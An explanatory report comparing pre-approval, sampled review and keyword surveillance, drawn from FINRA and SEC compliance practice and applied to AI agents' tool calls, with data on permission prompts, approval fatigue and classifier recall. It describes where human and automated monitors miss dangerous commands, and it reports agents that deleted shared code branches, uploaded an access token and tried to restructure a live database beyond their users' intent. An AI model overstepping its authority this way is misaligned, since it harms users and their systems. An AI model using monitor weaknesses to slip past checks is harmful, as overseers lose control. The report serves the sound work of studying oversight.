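# Approving AI agents' actions in advance or reviewing a sample afterwards

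## What are pre-approval, sampled review and keyword surveillance?

Pre-approval, sampled review and keyword surveillance are three ways to supervise work when there is too much of it for anyone to check in full. In pre-approval, a reviewer must allow an action before it can take effect. In sampled review, people examine a sample of actions after they take effect. In keyword surveillance, a program searches messages or records for words and phrases on a list (a lexicon), and people look at what it finds.

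Compliance departments, which check whether a firm's staff follow the law and the firm's own rules, used all three methods long before AI agents existed. Much of the written guidance comes from the securities industry. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body, oversees US brokerage firms. Its *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007) describes reviewing staff emails by lexicon (keyword) search, random sampling or a combination of the two.

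AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks through other software, now raise the same problem. An organisation whose agents take thousands of actions a day cannot have a person study each one. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warned brokerage firms about agents that act without human validation and approval, or beyond the authority their users intended.

### One broker's message

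Suppose a broker writes to clients that a bond fund "guarantees 6% a year." The fund guarantees no such return, and FINRA prohibits false, exaggerated or misleading claims in all of a firm's communications.

Under pre-approval, the broker gives the draft to a principal, a licensed supervisor with authority to approve and review the work of others, before any client reads it. The principal can strike the sentence, ask for a new draft or refuse the message. The broker has to wait for this review, and a principal has to read the harmless drafts as well as the bad ones. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* requires this approval for written messages that reach more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, although FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposes letting firms decide which categories need it.

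Under sampled review, the broker sends the message on Monday morning and the clients read it that morning. The firm keeps a copy. Later in the week, its software selects a percentage of all messages, and a principal or the principal's delegate reads those. If the broker's message is among them, the reviewer may notice the false guarantee on Thursday. The three days since Monday are the detection delay, and a client may have bought the fund in that time. The reviewer can have the broker send a correction, and the firm can compensate the client and discipline the broker, but nobody can unsend the message. If the message isn't in the sample, no one at the firm reads it.

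The firm chooses a reasonable percentage. FINRA sets no minimum, but suggests that a broker with a disciplinary history may warrant having a larger share of messages reviewed than a colleague without one. Reviewing riskier people, products or actions more often is called risk-based sampling. Opening a message does not count as reviewing it. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires the firm to record who reviewed which message, on what date, and what the firm did about any significant problem.

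Under keyword surveillance, a program compares every message with the lexicon. If "guarantee" is on the list, the program puts the broker's message in a queue for a reviewer, who reads it and decides what to do. Unlike a sample, the search covers every message, but people read only the hits, and a firm may leave some of those unread if it writes down its reasons. The same false promise goes unread if it is made in words that are not on the list. Harmless text can also trigger the search. Many firms end their emails with a disclaimer such as "firm does not guarantee", which would flag every email they send, so FINRA advises them to use a system that can leave disclaimers out of the search.

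### What counts as an agent's action

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The model itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the details to pass to it. A call to a refund tool, for example, might include an order number and an amount. The software around the model carries out the call and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes this as a loop of planning, acting, observing and adjusting, which runs until the task is done or the agent needs something from a person.

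A tool call may be a command on a computer, a payment, a message or a change to a database. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for logging what software does, gives the examples of emailing a colleague and completing a financial transaction. The tool call is the natural unit for a supervisor to count because it corresponds to a single message or trade at a brokerage firm. The model only requests the action and other software performs it, so the request can be checked before the action happens.

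Harmful tool calls may not look malicious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from inside the company. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was trying to help but went further than its user intended. In another case, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else.

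### One agent's refund

An online shop uses an AI agent for customer service. A customer reports that an $80 kettle arrived broken, and the agent calls the refund tool with the amount $800.

If the shop uses pre-approval, the payment does not go out until a reviewer approves it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes this process for an agent that cancels orders, and a refund would work the same way. The software records a request for approval instead of running the tool, and saves the state of the agent's work. Once a reviewer approves or rejects the request, the agent carries on from where it stopped, even if the answer takes until the next day. A reviewer who compares the $800 with the price of the kettle can stop the payment, but the customer has to wait for the review.

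Such a request is called a permission prompt when the software puts it to the agent's own user. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, describes a typical one, which gives a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can answer yes or no and attach a comment for the agent. Many prompts also let the user say yes and not be asked again about commands of the same form. For a command like this, that answer saves a rule that applies to later sessions in the same project, so a single answer can exempt many future actions from the user's review. The option has obvious appeal for people who face a long run of prompts, and they are also prone to approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as requests accumulate.

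If the shop relies on sampled review, the $800 goes out within seconds and the payment is logged. A reviewer who samples that entry the next morning can ask the customer to return the difference or write it off. The reviewer can also have someone correct the agent's instructions before it repeats the mistake, which may be worth more than the $720.

What a reviewer can find out depends on what the log contains. Anthropic says the log for Cowork, its agent for office work, records the user, the time, the text of the user's request, the tool, the details passed to it and whether the call succeeded. The log also records whether the call was accepted or rejected and whether a person, a setting or a custom script made that decision. An identifier links everything that followed from one request. Claude Code can export similar records, but they leave out the text of requests and the details of tool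 calls unless an administrator turns them on. Without those details, the shop's reviewer would learn that the refund tool ran but not the amount refunded. OpenTelemetry has standard fields for a tool call's details and result, but a developer still has to fill them in.

The shop can use keyword surveillance on the agent with a small change. A lexicon can search the agent's emails to customers just as it searches a broker's, and a numeric rule such as "flag any refund above $500" can check the refunds. The shop could run that rule on yesterday's log or just before each payment, when it could still hold back the $800.

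### When, how much and by whom

As the $500 rule shows, the usual names of the methods combine choices that an organisation can make separately: when review happens, what share of actions it covers, and whether a person or a program does it. A program can check actions in advance, although people tend to assume that advance checks need a person and that automated checks come afterwards.

| Arrangement | When | Share reviewed | By whom |
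|---|---|---|---|
| Principal approves mass mailings | Before | All in that category | Person |
| Random sample of sent emails | After | A chosen percentage | Person |
| Lexicon search of sent emails | After | All searched, hits read | Program, then person |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Before | All but exempt actions | Program |
| Claude Code's "accept edits" mode, for file edits | After | Whatever the user chooses to read | Person |

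Claude Code's auto mode is the clearest case of a program that checks in advance. It uses a blocking classifier, a model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, decides whether the user authorised the proposed action, and can stop it before it runs. According to Anthropic, recent versions of Claude Code start in this mode by default in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code, and users who want to approve actions themselves can switch to a manual mode. In the design Anthropic describes, file reads and edits inside the user's own project skip the classifier. A company could send every action through such a check if it were willing to pay for the computing and accept the delay.

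In "accept edits" mode, the agent changes files immediately and the user reads the changes later. A careful user might read every change, which would be complete human review after the fact. According to FINRA, brokerage firms also had to have people review all of their brokers' correspondence about soliciting or executing trades until 1998, and this became difficult as email use grew.

The phrase "human in the loop" blurs the same choices. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic found that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way and 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% counts calls that a person approved together with calls that a person was merely on hand to interrupt. The figure is also rough, because Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the calls and could not see any review that customers did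 later in their own systems.

### Measuring what a method catches

Four measures describe how well any of these methods works. Suppose a firm's staff send 1,000 messages in a week, of which 40 break the rules and 960 are harmless. The base rate, the share of all items that are in fact harmful or in breach, is 4%. A lexicon search flags 80 messages. Reviewers read all 80 and correctly find that 32 break the rules and 48 do not.

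Recall is the share of harmful items that the method finds, here 32 out of 40, or 80%. Some publications instead give the false negative rate, the share of harmful items that the method misses, here 8 out of 40, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 32 out of 80, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the method wrongly flags, here 48 out of 960, or 5%.

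In this example the false positive rate is 5%, but 60% of the flags are wrong. The false positive rate is the share of all harmless messages that are flagged, and harmless messages outnumber bad ones by 24 to 1, so the 5% that are flagged outnumber the bad messages that are flagged. The firm can work out precision from the 80 messages its reviewers have read, but to work out recall it also needs an estimate of how many bad messages are among the 920 that nobody opened.

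The same measures apply to people. A principal who approves drafts or a user who answers permission prompts also lets some harmful items through and stops some harmless ones.

### A company with 100,000 actions a day

Some round, invented figures make the methods easier to compare. A company's AI agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, a base rate of one in 10,000. The company has ten reviewers who can each examine 300 actions a day, so together they can examine 3,000, or 3% of the total. It would need about 333 reviewers to pre-approve every action. The company does not know how many actions are harmful, or which ones.

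## How do compliance departments decide which method an activity gets?

A company whose reviewers can examine only 3% of its agents' actions has to choose which ones. US brokerage firms face a similar choice about their staff's messages and trades, but FINRA makes part of it for them by requiring advance approval of most written material that reaches many ordinary investors. For other messages, each firm decides how much to review and can do most of that review after the messages are sent.

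### The 25-investor line

FINRA sorts written communications by audience. A retail communication reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, and correspondence reaches 25 or fewer. An institutional communication goes only to institutional investors, a group that includes government bodies, other brokerage firms and employee benefit plans with at least 100 participants.

Suppose the broker who wrote that a bond fund "guarantees 6% a year" wants to send the message to 26 retail clients. A principal has to approve it first. If it is going to only 25 retail clients, or only to a county government, the firm can let the broker send it without prior approval and review a sample of messages later, which may not include this one. FINRA prohibits the false claim in all three cases, but they differ in how many people might act on it and how well those people can judge it. A firm can't avoid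 the approval requirement by sending an advertisement to an institution if it has reason to believe the institution will pass it on to retail investors.

Some retail communications can go out without a principal's approval. A firm can reuse an advertisement that another firm has filed with FINRA if FINRA's staff have replied that it appears to meet the standards and the firm reusing it makes no material change. A principal also does not have to approve posts on interactive online forums, market commentary that falls outside FINRA's definition of a research report and makes no recommendation, or messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services, such as a notice of holiday opening hours. The firm must still supervise these three kinds of communication as it would correspondence. FINRA can grant further exemptions for good cause.

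Whatever sampling rate a firm chooses, FINRA expects its review of correspondence to identify customer complaints, instructions, money and securities, and any subject that another rule singles out. The firm decides how much of the remaining correspondence to read according to risk. FINRA also requires a principal to review all of a firm's transactions, but the principal need not examine each one in detail if the firm has a reasonable system for finding the areas with the most violations and the greatest risks.

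FINRA divides its own reviews of advertising along similar lines. For its first year, a new firm must file widely published material with FINRA at least ten business days before first use. Firms must also file in advance any fund advertisement that contains performance rankings devised by the fund company, and must withhold it until they have made any changes FINRA requires. They can file most other fund advertisements up to ten business days after first use. A firm that updates only the statistics in a template it has already filed does not have to file again. FINRA can spot-check any firm, and if it finds that a firm has departed from the standards, it can order that firm to file in advance.

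From 2023 to 2025, FINRA reviewed 4,501 required filings before firms used the material and 172,898 (about 97% of the total) after firms had started using it.

### How brokerage firms stopped reading everything

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became part of FINRA in 2007, stopped requiring firms to review all of their brokers' correspondence in 1998 because of email. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator that approves such rule changes, had agreed to the new rules on December 31, 1997. NASD's *Notice to Members 98-11* (1998) explained them to firms.

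A firm could now let messages go out without prior review, but only if it wrote procedures suited to its business, trained staff to follow them, tested whether they did, and kept records of how and when it had trained each employee. The procedures had to state which types of messages the firm would review before use and which afterwards, who would review them, and the minimum frequency of review.

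NASD allowed sampling within limits. Reviewers had to read some of every broker's correspondence with the public, and firms had to consider each broker's history of complaints and discipline. Firms could not use a broker's training or experience as a reason to cut review to a minimum. They also had to forbid electronic messages to the public that they could not supervise, which could mean banning email to customers from home computers. NASD expected some firms to keep reviewing all outgoing mail in advance, because a good system for reviewing electronic messages was complex and expensive to set up.

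Incoming paper mail was a harder case. The SEC worried that a broker who opened letters alone could hide a complaint or take a cheque, so NASD at first told firms to review all incoming mail. The SEC received 14 letters of objection, mostly from the insurance industry. The objectors pointed out that in an office of one or two people, a principal could hardly open every letter before the broker saw it.

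NASD's *Notice to Members 99-03* (1999) replaced the requirement with one that depended on the office's structure. Where the structure allowed it, someone outside the broker's control had to open the mail first. In other offices, the firm could have brokers forward their opened mail to a manager every week, or keep a log of cheques for the supervising branch. It could also give clients a central address for complaints, and have branch examiners check that brokers were following the procedures.

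The SEC considered these substitutes weaker than prior review. According to the SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change* (1998), firms should open mail first wherever practicable, and those that could not should use several substitutes together. Combining them helps because a dishonest broker can leave a cheque out of the log or a letter out of the weekly bundle, but has less control over whether a client telephones head office to ask where the money went. The SEC also expected a firm that learned of suspicious activity by a broker to review that broker more thoroughly, including the broker's correspondence.

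### How much to review, and how soon

Under the 1998 rules, firms had to work out how much to sample. In 2007 FINRA gave them factors to consider but did not set a percentage. A firm could set one percentage for a whole branch or department, or a different one for each person. It could base the figure on the size of the office, the type of business and customers, and whether a supervisor worked in the same location.

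FINRA also told firms to set deadlines for reviewers and to consider how quickly a late review loses its value in their line of business. A firm with mostly retail customers might need to review more often than one that deals only with institutions. Two firms that each read 5% of their messages could therefore protect their clients very differently if one reads them the next day and the other a month later.

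FINRA recommended that firms consider combining lexicon searches with random samples, since a sample might pick up a message whose author had avoided the listed words. It suggested adding random review especially when a firm lacks confidence in its lexicon. It also suggested that compliance staff sometimes reread messages a line supervisor had already reviewed, for example when problems at a branch had led to an internal investigation of a broker.

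One commenter on the draft guidance wanted firms to decide, based on risk, whether to supervise text messages at all, since many surveillance systems could not capture them. FINRA disagreed. It replied that the duty to supervise depends on a message's content and audience, and that a firm should consider how it will supervise a new channel before letting staff use it. Small firms said they might not be able to afford lexicon or sampling software, and FINRA allowed them to review by hand. A firm could therefore choose a cheaper method of review, but it still had to supervise business messages that were difficult to collect.

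Under the 2007 guidance, firms still had to obtain written approval before they corrected an order error or changed the account named on an order. Such a change can move a profitable trade from one customer to another. These changes are also far less frequent than ordinary emails, so approving them in advance takes little work and may prevent serious harm.

### The SEC's decision on investment advisers

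The SEC considered a pre-approval rule for investment advisers, who have separate rules from brokers, but decided against it. The 2019 proposal would have required a designated employee to review and approve most advertisements before an adviser published them. It exempted live broadcasts and messages to a single person or household.

The SEC dropped this requirement when it adopted its new marketing rule in December 2020, after commenters objected to the cost and the delay. It relied instead on its existing compliance rule, which requires advisers to have written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations and lets each adviser fit its methods to its business. The SEC suggested that an adviser could approve advertisements in advance, review a sample chosen by risk, or approve templates. Commissioners Allison Herren Lee and Caroline Crenshaw objected to the change.

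If a firm must approve every advertisement, an examiner can easily check that each one has an approval on file. Whether a firm's policies are "reasonably designed" is more open to argument, and the firm may learn that they were inadequate only after clients have read something misleading. But an approval on file does not show that anyone read the advertisement carefully, and at a small adviser the only person available to approve an advertisement may be the one who wrote it.

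The SEC can still punish firms that have no suitable policies. In 2024 it fined five advisers for advertising hypothetical performance without adopting the required policies about who should see the advertisements (Almazora, 2026, *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*).

### FINRA's proposal of July 2026

Under its July 2026 proposal, FINRA would no longer require a principal to approve nearly all retail communications before use, roughly the change NASD made for correspondence in 1998. Each firm would instead write procedures that set out which categories need approval. If the procedures let any category go out without prior review, the firm would have to train its staff, document the training and check that people follow the procedures. It would also have to keep evidence of all this and show it to FINRA on request. FINRA already applies much the same standard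 to institutional communications.

The proposal lists eight factors for firms to consider. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from FINRA.

| Factor | Example that might call for approval first |
|---|---|
| Nature and complexity of the product, and the firm's or broker's familiarity with it | A broker's first message about a fund that invests with borrowed money |
| Qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the message, including paid endorsers | A video by a paid influencer with no securities training |
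| Whether it makes a recommendation or promotes the firm's products or services | An email that urges clients to buy a bond fund this week |
| Whether it promotes a product or service offered through an affiliate or another company | An advertisement for a sister company's insurance policy |
| Whether it appears tailored to a specific audience or individual | A retirement offer addressed to recently widowed clients |
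| Performance data, rankings or comparisons | A chart that ranks a fund above its competitors |
| Medium and method of distribution | A public post that thousands of people can share |
| History of problems found in earlier reviews | A message from a broker whose last two advertisements needed correction |

Firms could add their own factors. FINRA does not weight the eight factors or set a score at which approval becomes compulsory, so two firms might reasonably treat the same advertisement differently. Most firms would probably require approval for the bond fund message, since it promotes a product and makes a claim about returns. The number of recipients would no longer determine whether a message needs approval, although a firm could consider it as part of the method of distribution.

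FINRA's reasons concern social media and AI. Its current rules require approval for static posts but not for interactive ones. This distinction is now hard to apply because readers can comment on or share almost anything. It is also a poor guide to risk, because an influencer who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest can mislead people in either kind of post.

AI-generated messages also make the present rule hard to apply. To tell whether a message needs approval, a firm must know how widely it will circulate and whether it recommends or promotes anything. A chatbot's answers may count as correspondence, institutional communications or retail communications, depending on their nature. FINRA adds that the potential speed and volume of AI-generated messages make this harder. Commenters also told FINRA that compulsory approval by a principal does not fit well with extensive use of AI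 to review or approve communications.

The number of messages a program can write in a day explains why principals may be unable to keep up, but it doesn't make any one message safer, so it supports only part of FINRA's proposal. The proposal also depends on firms being able to tell which messages carry less risk. A firm that sorts them badly would exempt some messages that needed approval.

FINRA would still require all communications to be fair, balanced and not misleading, and firms would remain fully responsible for them whether a person or an AI model wrote the text. A principal would still have to review research reports for retail investors before first use and approve any communication before the firm filed it with FINRA. Firms could continue to approve every retail communication if they preferred.

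The proposal would also change FINRA's filing requirements. It would tighten one by starting a new firm's year of advance filing at its first filing instead of the date it joined FINRA, because many new firms file nothing for months, which shortens the review period. It would loosen another by letting firms file fund advertisements with self-devised rankings within ten business days after use instead of beforehand. FINRA cites these advertisements' relatively low rate of noncompliance.

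FINRA accepts that the new approach may reduce oversight of some communications, but does not expect a material loss of investor protection, partly because the content standards would not change and firms would still be responsible for meeting them. These safeguards may discourage a misleading advertisement, and they determine who is held responsible for it later, but they do not prevent its publication. FINRA makes a similar point about the fund rankings, saying that investors may become more likely to act on false information before anyone corrects it.

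### Responses to the proposal

Several commenters who supported the proposal cited the shortage of reviewers. Matt Collins wrote that brokers and outside parties can now create a lot of content relative to the staff available to check it. He also asked FINRA for more guidance on how firms should carry out and document risk-based supervision. Sean Mannello, a principal who supervises advertising, wanted firms to be free to assign reviewers where they would be most useful. The American Securities Association, a trade group, praised the proposal in a September 11 letter, according to Targeted News Service.

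In its *Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, the International Council for Derivative Trading (ICFDT) also supported the change, but saw a problem with the factor about the preparer's qualifications. When an AI model drafts an advertisement, there is no human author whose qualifications a firm can consider. ICFDT asked FINRA to confirm that the factor applies to the person who reviews the advertisement. FINRA's notice partly does this by saying that firms may consider the qualifications of the people who supervise, validate or review the AI tool. Whose qualifications count would matter to a firm deciding whether to exempt AI-written material, because the same draft could look high-risk or low-risk depending on the answer.

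The debate began before the July proposal, when FINRA asked in 2025 for views on modernising its rules in general. ThinkAdvisor's *BDs Demand a Revamp of These FINRA Rules* (2025) reported that the Financial Services Institute, an industry group, wanted a risk-based approach to advertising reviews and approvals, which is close to what FINRA later proposed. SIFMA's *Regulatory Notice 25-04* (2025), a letter from a large securities industry association, welcomed the effort to modernise. FINRA lists both that letter and *Comment Letter Regarding FINRA Regulatory Notice 25-04* (2025), from PIABA, a bar association whose members represent investors in disputes, among those that raised the communications rule.

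State regulators were more cautious. Their association, NASAA (2025), told FINRA that any changes should be narrow and targeted and should put investor protection first. It was commenting on the review as a whole and left open its position on specific proposals. Two commenters had objected more directly when FINRA was drafting the present supervision rule, arguing that risk-based review of trades and correspondence would weaken supervision, but FINRA kept the risk-based provisions.

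Comments on the July proposal closed on September 11, 2026. In early December it was still a proposal, and the existing approval requirement still applied. In October the SEC approved a separate change to the same rule, on projections of investment performance. Almazora reports that firms will be able to publish projections if, among other conditions, they have policies to ensure the material suits its intended audience. FINRA first raised that idea in February 2017, so a change to this rule can take many years to come into force.

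### Rules for employees' own trades

The SEC divides review differently for personal trading by investment advisers' staff. Its Rule 204A-1 covers employees who can see clients' trades or the firm's unpublished recommendations and might use this information for their own profit. These employees need the firm's approval before they buy shares in an initial public offering or a private placement. They can make most other trades without approval but must report them within 30 days after the end of the quarter. They don't have to report some holdings, such as US Treasury bonds.

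The size of the trade doesn't affect which method applies. An employee who wants to put $1,000 into a private placement needs approval first, while one who buys $1 million of listed shares on January 2 need not report it until April 30. The SEC singled out offerings because places in them are often scarce. An employee who takes one may be taking a place that should have gone to a client, or accepting a favour from someone who wants the firm's business. Ordinary purchases are far more common, and a reviewer can compare them with clients' trades later to look for suspicious timing.

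Brokerage firms check employees' trades afterwards too. FINRA requires them to review trades in their employees' accounts, and in certain accounts of spouses and dependent children, for signs of insider trading or manipulation. If a trade looks suspicious, the firm must investigate promptly. If the firm finds a violation and has an investment banking business, it must report the violation to FINRA within five business days of completing the investigation.

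### What the choices have in common

Regulators usually reserve prior approval for acts that could affect many people, or people who cannot easily protect themselves. FINRA therefore treats a mailing to the public more strictly than a letter to a pension plan. The type of act also matters, sometimes more than its size. A recommendation needs more scrutiny than a notice of opening hours, and a small private placement needs more than a large purchase of listed shares.

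The choice also depends on the record of the person or firm. A broker with a disciplinary history may have more messages read, and a firm that breaks the advertising rules may have to file in advance. FINRA treats new firms strictly because they have no record to judge. An earlier check, such as the filing of a template, can reduce the need for another one, but only while the material stays essentially the same.

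Prior review is not always practical. Email made it unworkable to review all correspondence, and a one-person office had nobody else to open the post. In both cases regulators stopped requiring prior review on condition that firms took other measures, such as training staff and testing whether they followed the rules. FINRA's July proposal contains a similar condition.

None of these rules requires a firm to catch a particular share of violations. Regulators ask whether a firm's procedures are reasonable for its business and whether its staff follow them. A firm can meet that standard without knowing how many bad messages its reviewers miss.

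## How much does approval in advance catch?

Before a firm files an advertisement with FINRA, a principal has to approve it. FINRA's staff then review it, so their findings give a rough measure of what principals let through. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA (2026) judged that 10% of the 172,898 communications firms filed after first use and 24% of the 4,501 they filed before first use were noncompliant.

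The 10% comes to about 17,000 communications that a licensed supervisor had approved and investors could already see. Firms have ten business days to submit each filing, and in 2025 FINRA's staff took another 15 on average to review it. A fault that the supervisor missed could therefore stay in circulation for about five weeks.

Not all of these faults would harm an investor. FINRA's staff commonly object to misleading language, inadequate warnings about risk, and the way an advertisement presents past performance. But FINRA also counts a communication as noncompliant if its only faults are technical, and its figures don't separate those communications from the rest.

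The figures also can't show what share of faulty drafts the principals caught, because firms don't file the drafts their principals reject. Suppose a firm files 100 advertisements and FINRA faults ten of them. If the firm's principals had already stopped or corrected 30 other faulty drafts, they caught 75% (30 of 40), but if they had stopped or corrected only two, they caught about 17% (2 of 12).

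A principal approved the material in both groups before anyone used it, so the 24% and the 10% are not a comparison between checking before and checking after. The groups differ mainly in which firms and products they contain, because FINRA's rules require advance filing from new firms and for certain kinds of advertisement.

| Filings reviewed, 2023 to 2025 | Number | Noncompliant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
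| Before use: new firms' first-year filings | 1,295 | 889 | 69% |
| Before use: funds' self-devised rankings | 1,315 | 176 | 13% |
| Before use: all filings | 4,501 | about 1,080 | 24% |
| After use: investment company material | 150,295 | 14,479 | 10% |
| After use: all filings | 172,898 | about 17,300 | 10% |

New firms account for most of the failures among advance filings. The 3,206 advance filings from other firms had a failure rate of about 6%, which is lower than the rate for material filed after use. The closest comparison is between fund rankings, with a failure rate of 13%, and other investment company material, at 10%, but those advertisements also differ in content.

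Principals at the 153 new firms had approved all of that material, and FINRA still faulted 69% of it. FINRA describes the first year as a time when firms are still learning its standards, so these principals were probably not careless as a group. A reviewer who doesn't know a standard well can read a draft closely and still approve a violation.

### One dangerous command for each tester

A researcher can measure recall directly with a seeded test, which places a known bad item among the requests to see whether the reviewer stops it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a seeded test with 1,053 paid testers. The company hired them through a research vendor, and they knew it only as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered Claude Code's permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous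 command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's blocking classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands the two disagreed on, so the other combinations of decisions can be calculated.

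| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If both had checked every command, together they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, but some of the drop could have another cause, because Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command appeared, and people who click through prompts quickly may reach their fiftieth sooner. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, since about 83% of testers approved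 the command when they had seen few prompts.

The setting may explain some of those early approvals. The testers were not working in their own codebases, so they had no files of their own to lose and less idea of what a command might destroy. Some may have thought that nothing in a test environment could matter. They knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, but not that the evaluation concerned their answers to prompts. Developers at work have more at stake, but they also have deadlines.

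Anthropic describes the participants as professional testers in its text but as paid developers in the caption on its chart. The difference matters because someone who tests software for a living may not recognise a dangerous command that an experienced programmer would spot at once.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Recall alone can make a reviewer look more accurate than they are, because anyone who refused every request would score 100%. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published while announcing that the classifier would become the default. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted that people can't safely approve an endless run of actions, but pointed out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through.

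### Eighteen requests in plain language

People did much better in an experiment with fewer and simpler requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny each action, which came with a plain description of what it would do, including any recipient or amount.

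This group blocked about 60% of the actions that went too far. Only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling, and about 35% let the assistant read private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet. But 88% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would probably welcome. The participants denied only about 6% of the necessary actions, so they were not simply refusing everything. On average they spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds on each.

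Yan's experiment made the reviewers' job easier in one important respect, because 7 of the 18 actions (39%) were out of bounds and participants often saw requests they should refuse. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among what could be dozens of ordinary ones. Yan's participants were also judging whether an action exceeded a request, which is often a matter of opinion, and they had no real money or messages at risk.

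Suppose the company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, hired the 333 reviewers it would need to review every action in advance. If they performed like Anthropic's testers, they would stop one or two of the ten. If they performed like Yan's participants, they would stop six, but they would also refuse about 5,900 harmless actions a day. In practice they would probably refuse fewer harmless actions and also catch fewer harmful ones, because people who see almost nothing but harmless requests get used to saying yes.

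### Approvals in everyday use

Anthropic says Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March 2026. It suspects that many users approve by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because most prompts are for safe, routine commands. If one command in 10,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of commands.

There is better evidence that users read plans than that they read prompts. Claude can set out the steps it intends to take and ask the user to approve them before it begins, and users reject 39% of these plans. They may just prefer another approach, so the 39% is not a count of dangers averted, but they must have read a plan to object to it. A plan also comes once, when the user is thinking about the task, whereas prompts interrupt the user throughout the work.

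Experienced users seem to give up on approving each step. In a study of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users still paid some attention, since the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. They had moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in, which can correct a mistake but may come too late to prevent it.

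Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent did, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

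These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so the gap could appear even if the two modes were equally safe, provided the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 63 did serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63, the rate would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,600 auto mode sessions, again including all 63, the rate would be 2.4%.

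Users' choices could have a similar effect. Anthropic doesn't describe assigning the modes at random, and people may keep manual approval for work on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. Some harmful actions in manual sessions may never have triggered a prompt, because many users have standing rules that let whole classes of commands run without approval. The grading could also favour auto mode if the model that graded the sessions missed the same kinds of harmful action as the classifier. The comparison is still useful because it covers real work and found a difference in the same direction as the tester study, but it is weak evidence for the size of that difference.

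### Why more requests can mean fewer catches

Requiring approval for more actions could let more harmful ones through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simple model to show how. An automatic screen gives each proposed action a risk score, allows the low-scoring actions and escalates the rest to a human reviewer. A harmful action can get through because the screen allows it or because the reviewer does. Escalating more actions reduces the first kind of miss but tires the reviewer, which increases the second.

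Turan assumes that a reviewer catches everything up to some number of requests, the reviewer's capacity, and then gets steadily worse. If *n* is the number of requests so far and *C* is the capacity, the chance of catching a harmful action is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

Each request beyond the capacity lowers the chance by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the chance is 100% at the 25th request, 80% at the 35th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

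Suppose this reviewer's agents propose 125 actions over a day, including ten harmful ones spaced evenly. If the screen escalates all 125, the reviewer's average chance of catching a harmful action is about 48%, so the reviewer stops about five of the ten. If the screen escalates only 50 actions, including eight of the harmful ones, the average chance of catching each of those eight is 87%. The reviewer then stops about seven, even though the other two go through without any human check.

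Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, chosen to include many ambiguous and disguised ones. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and an AI model scored the others.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
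| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

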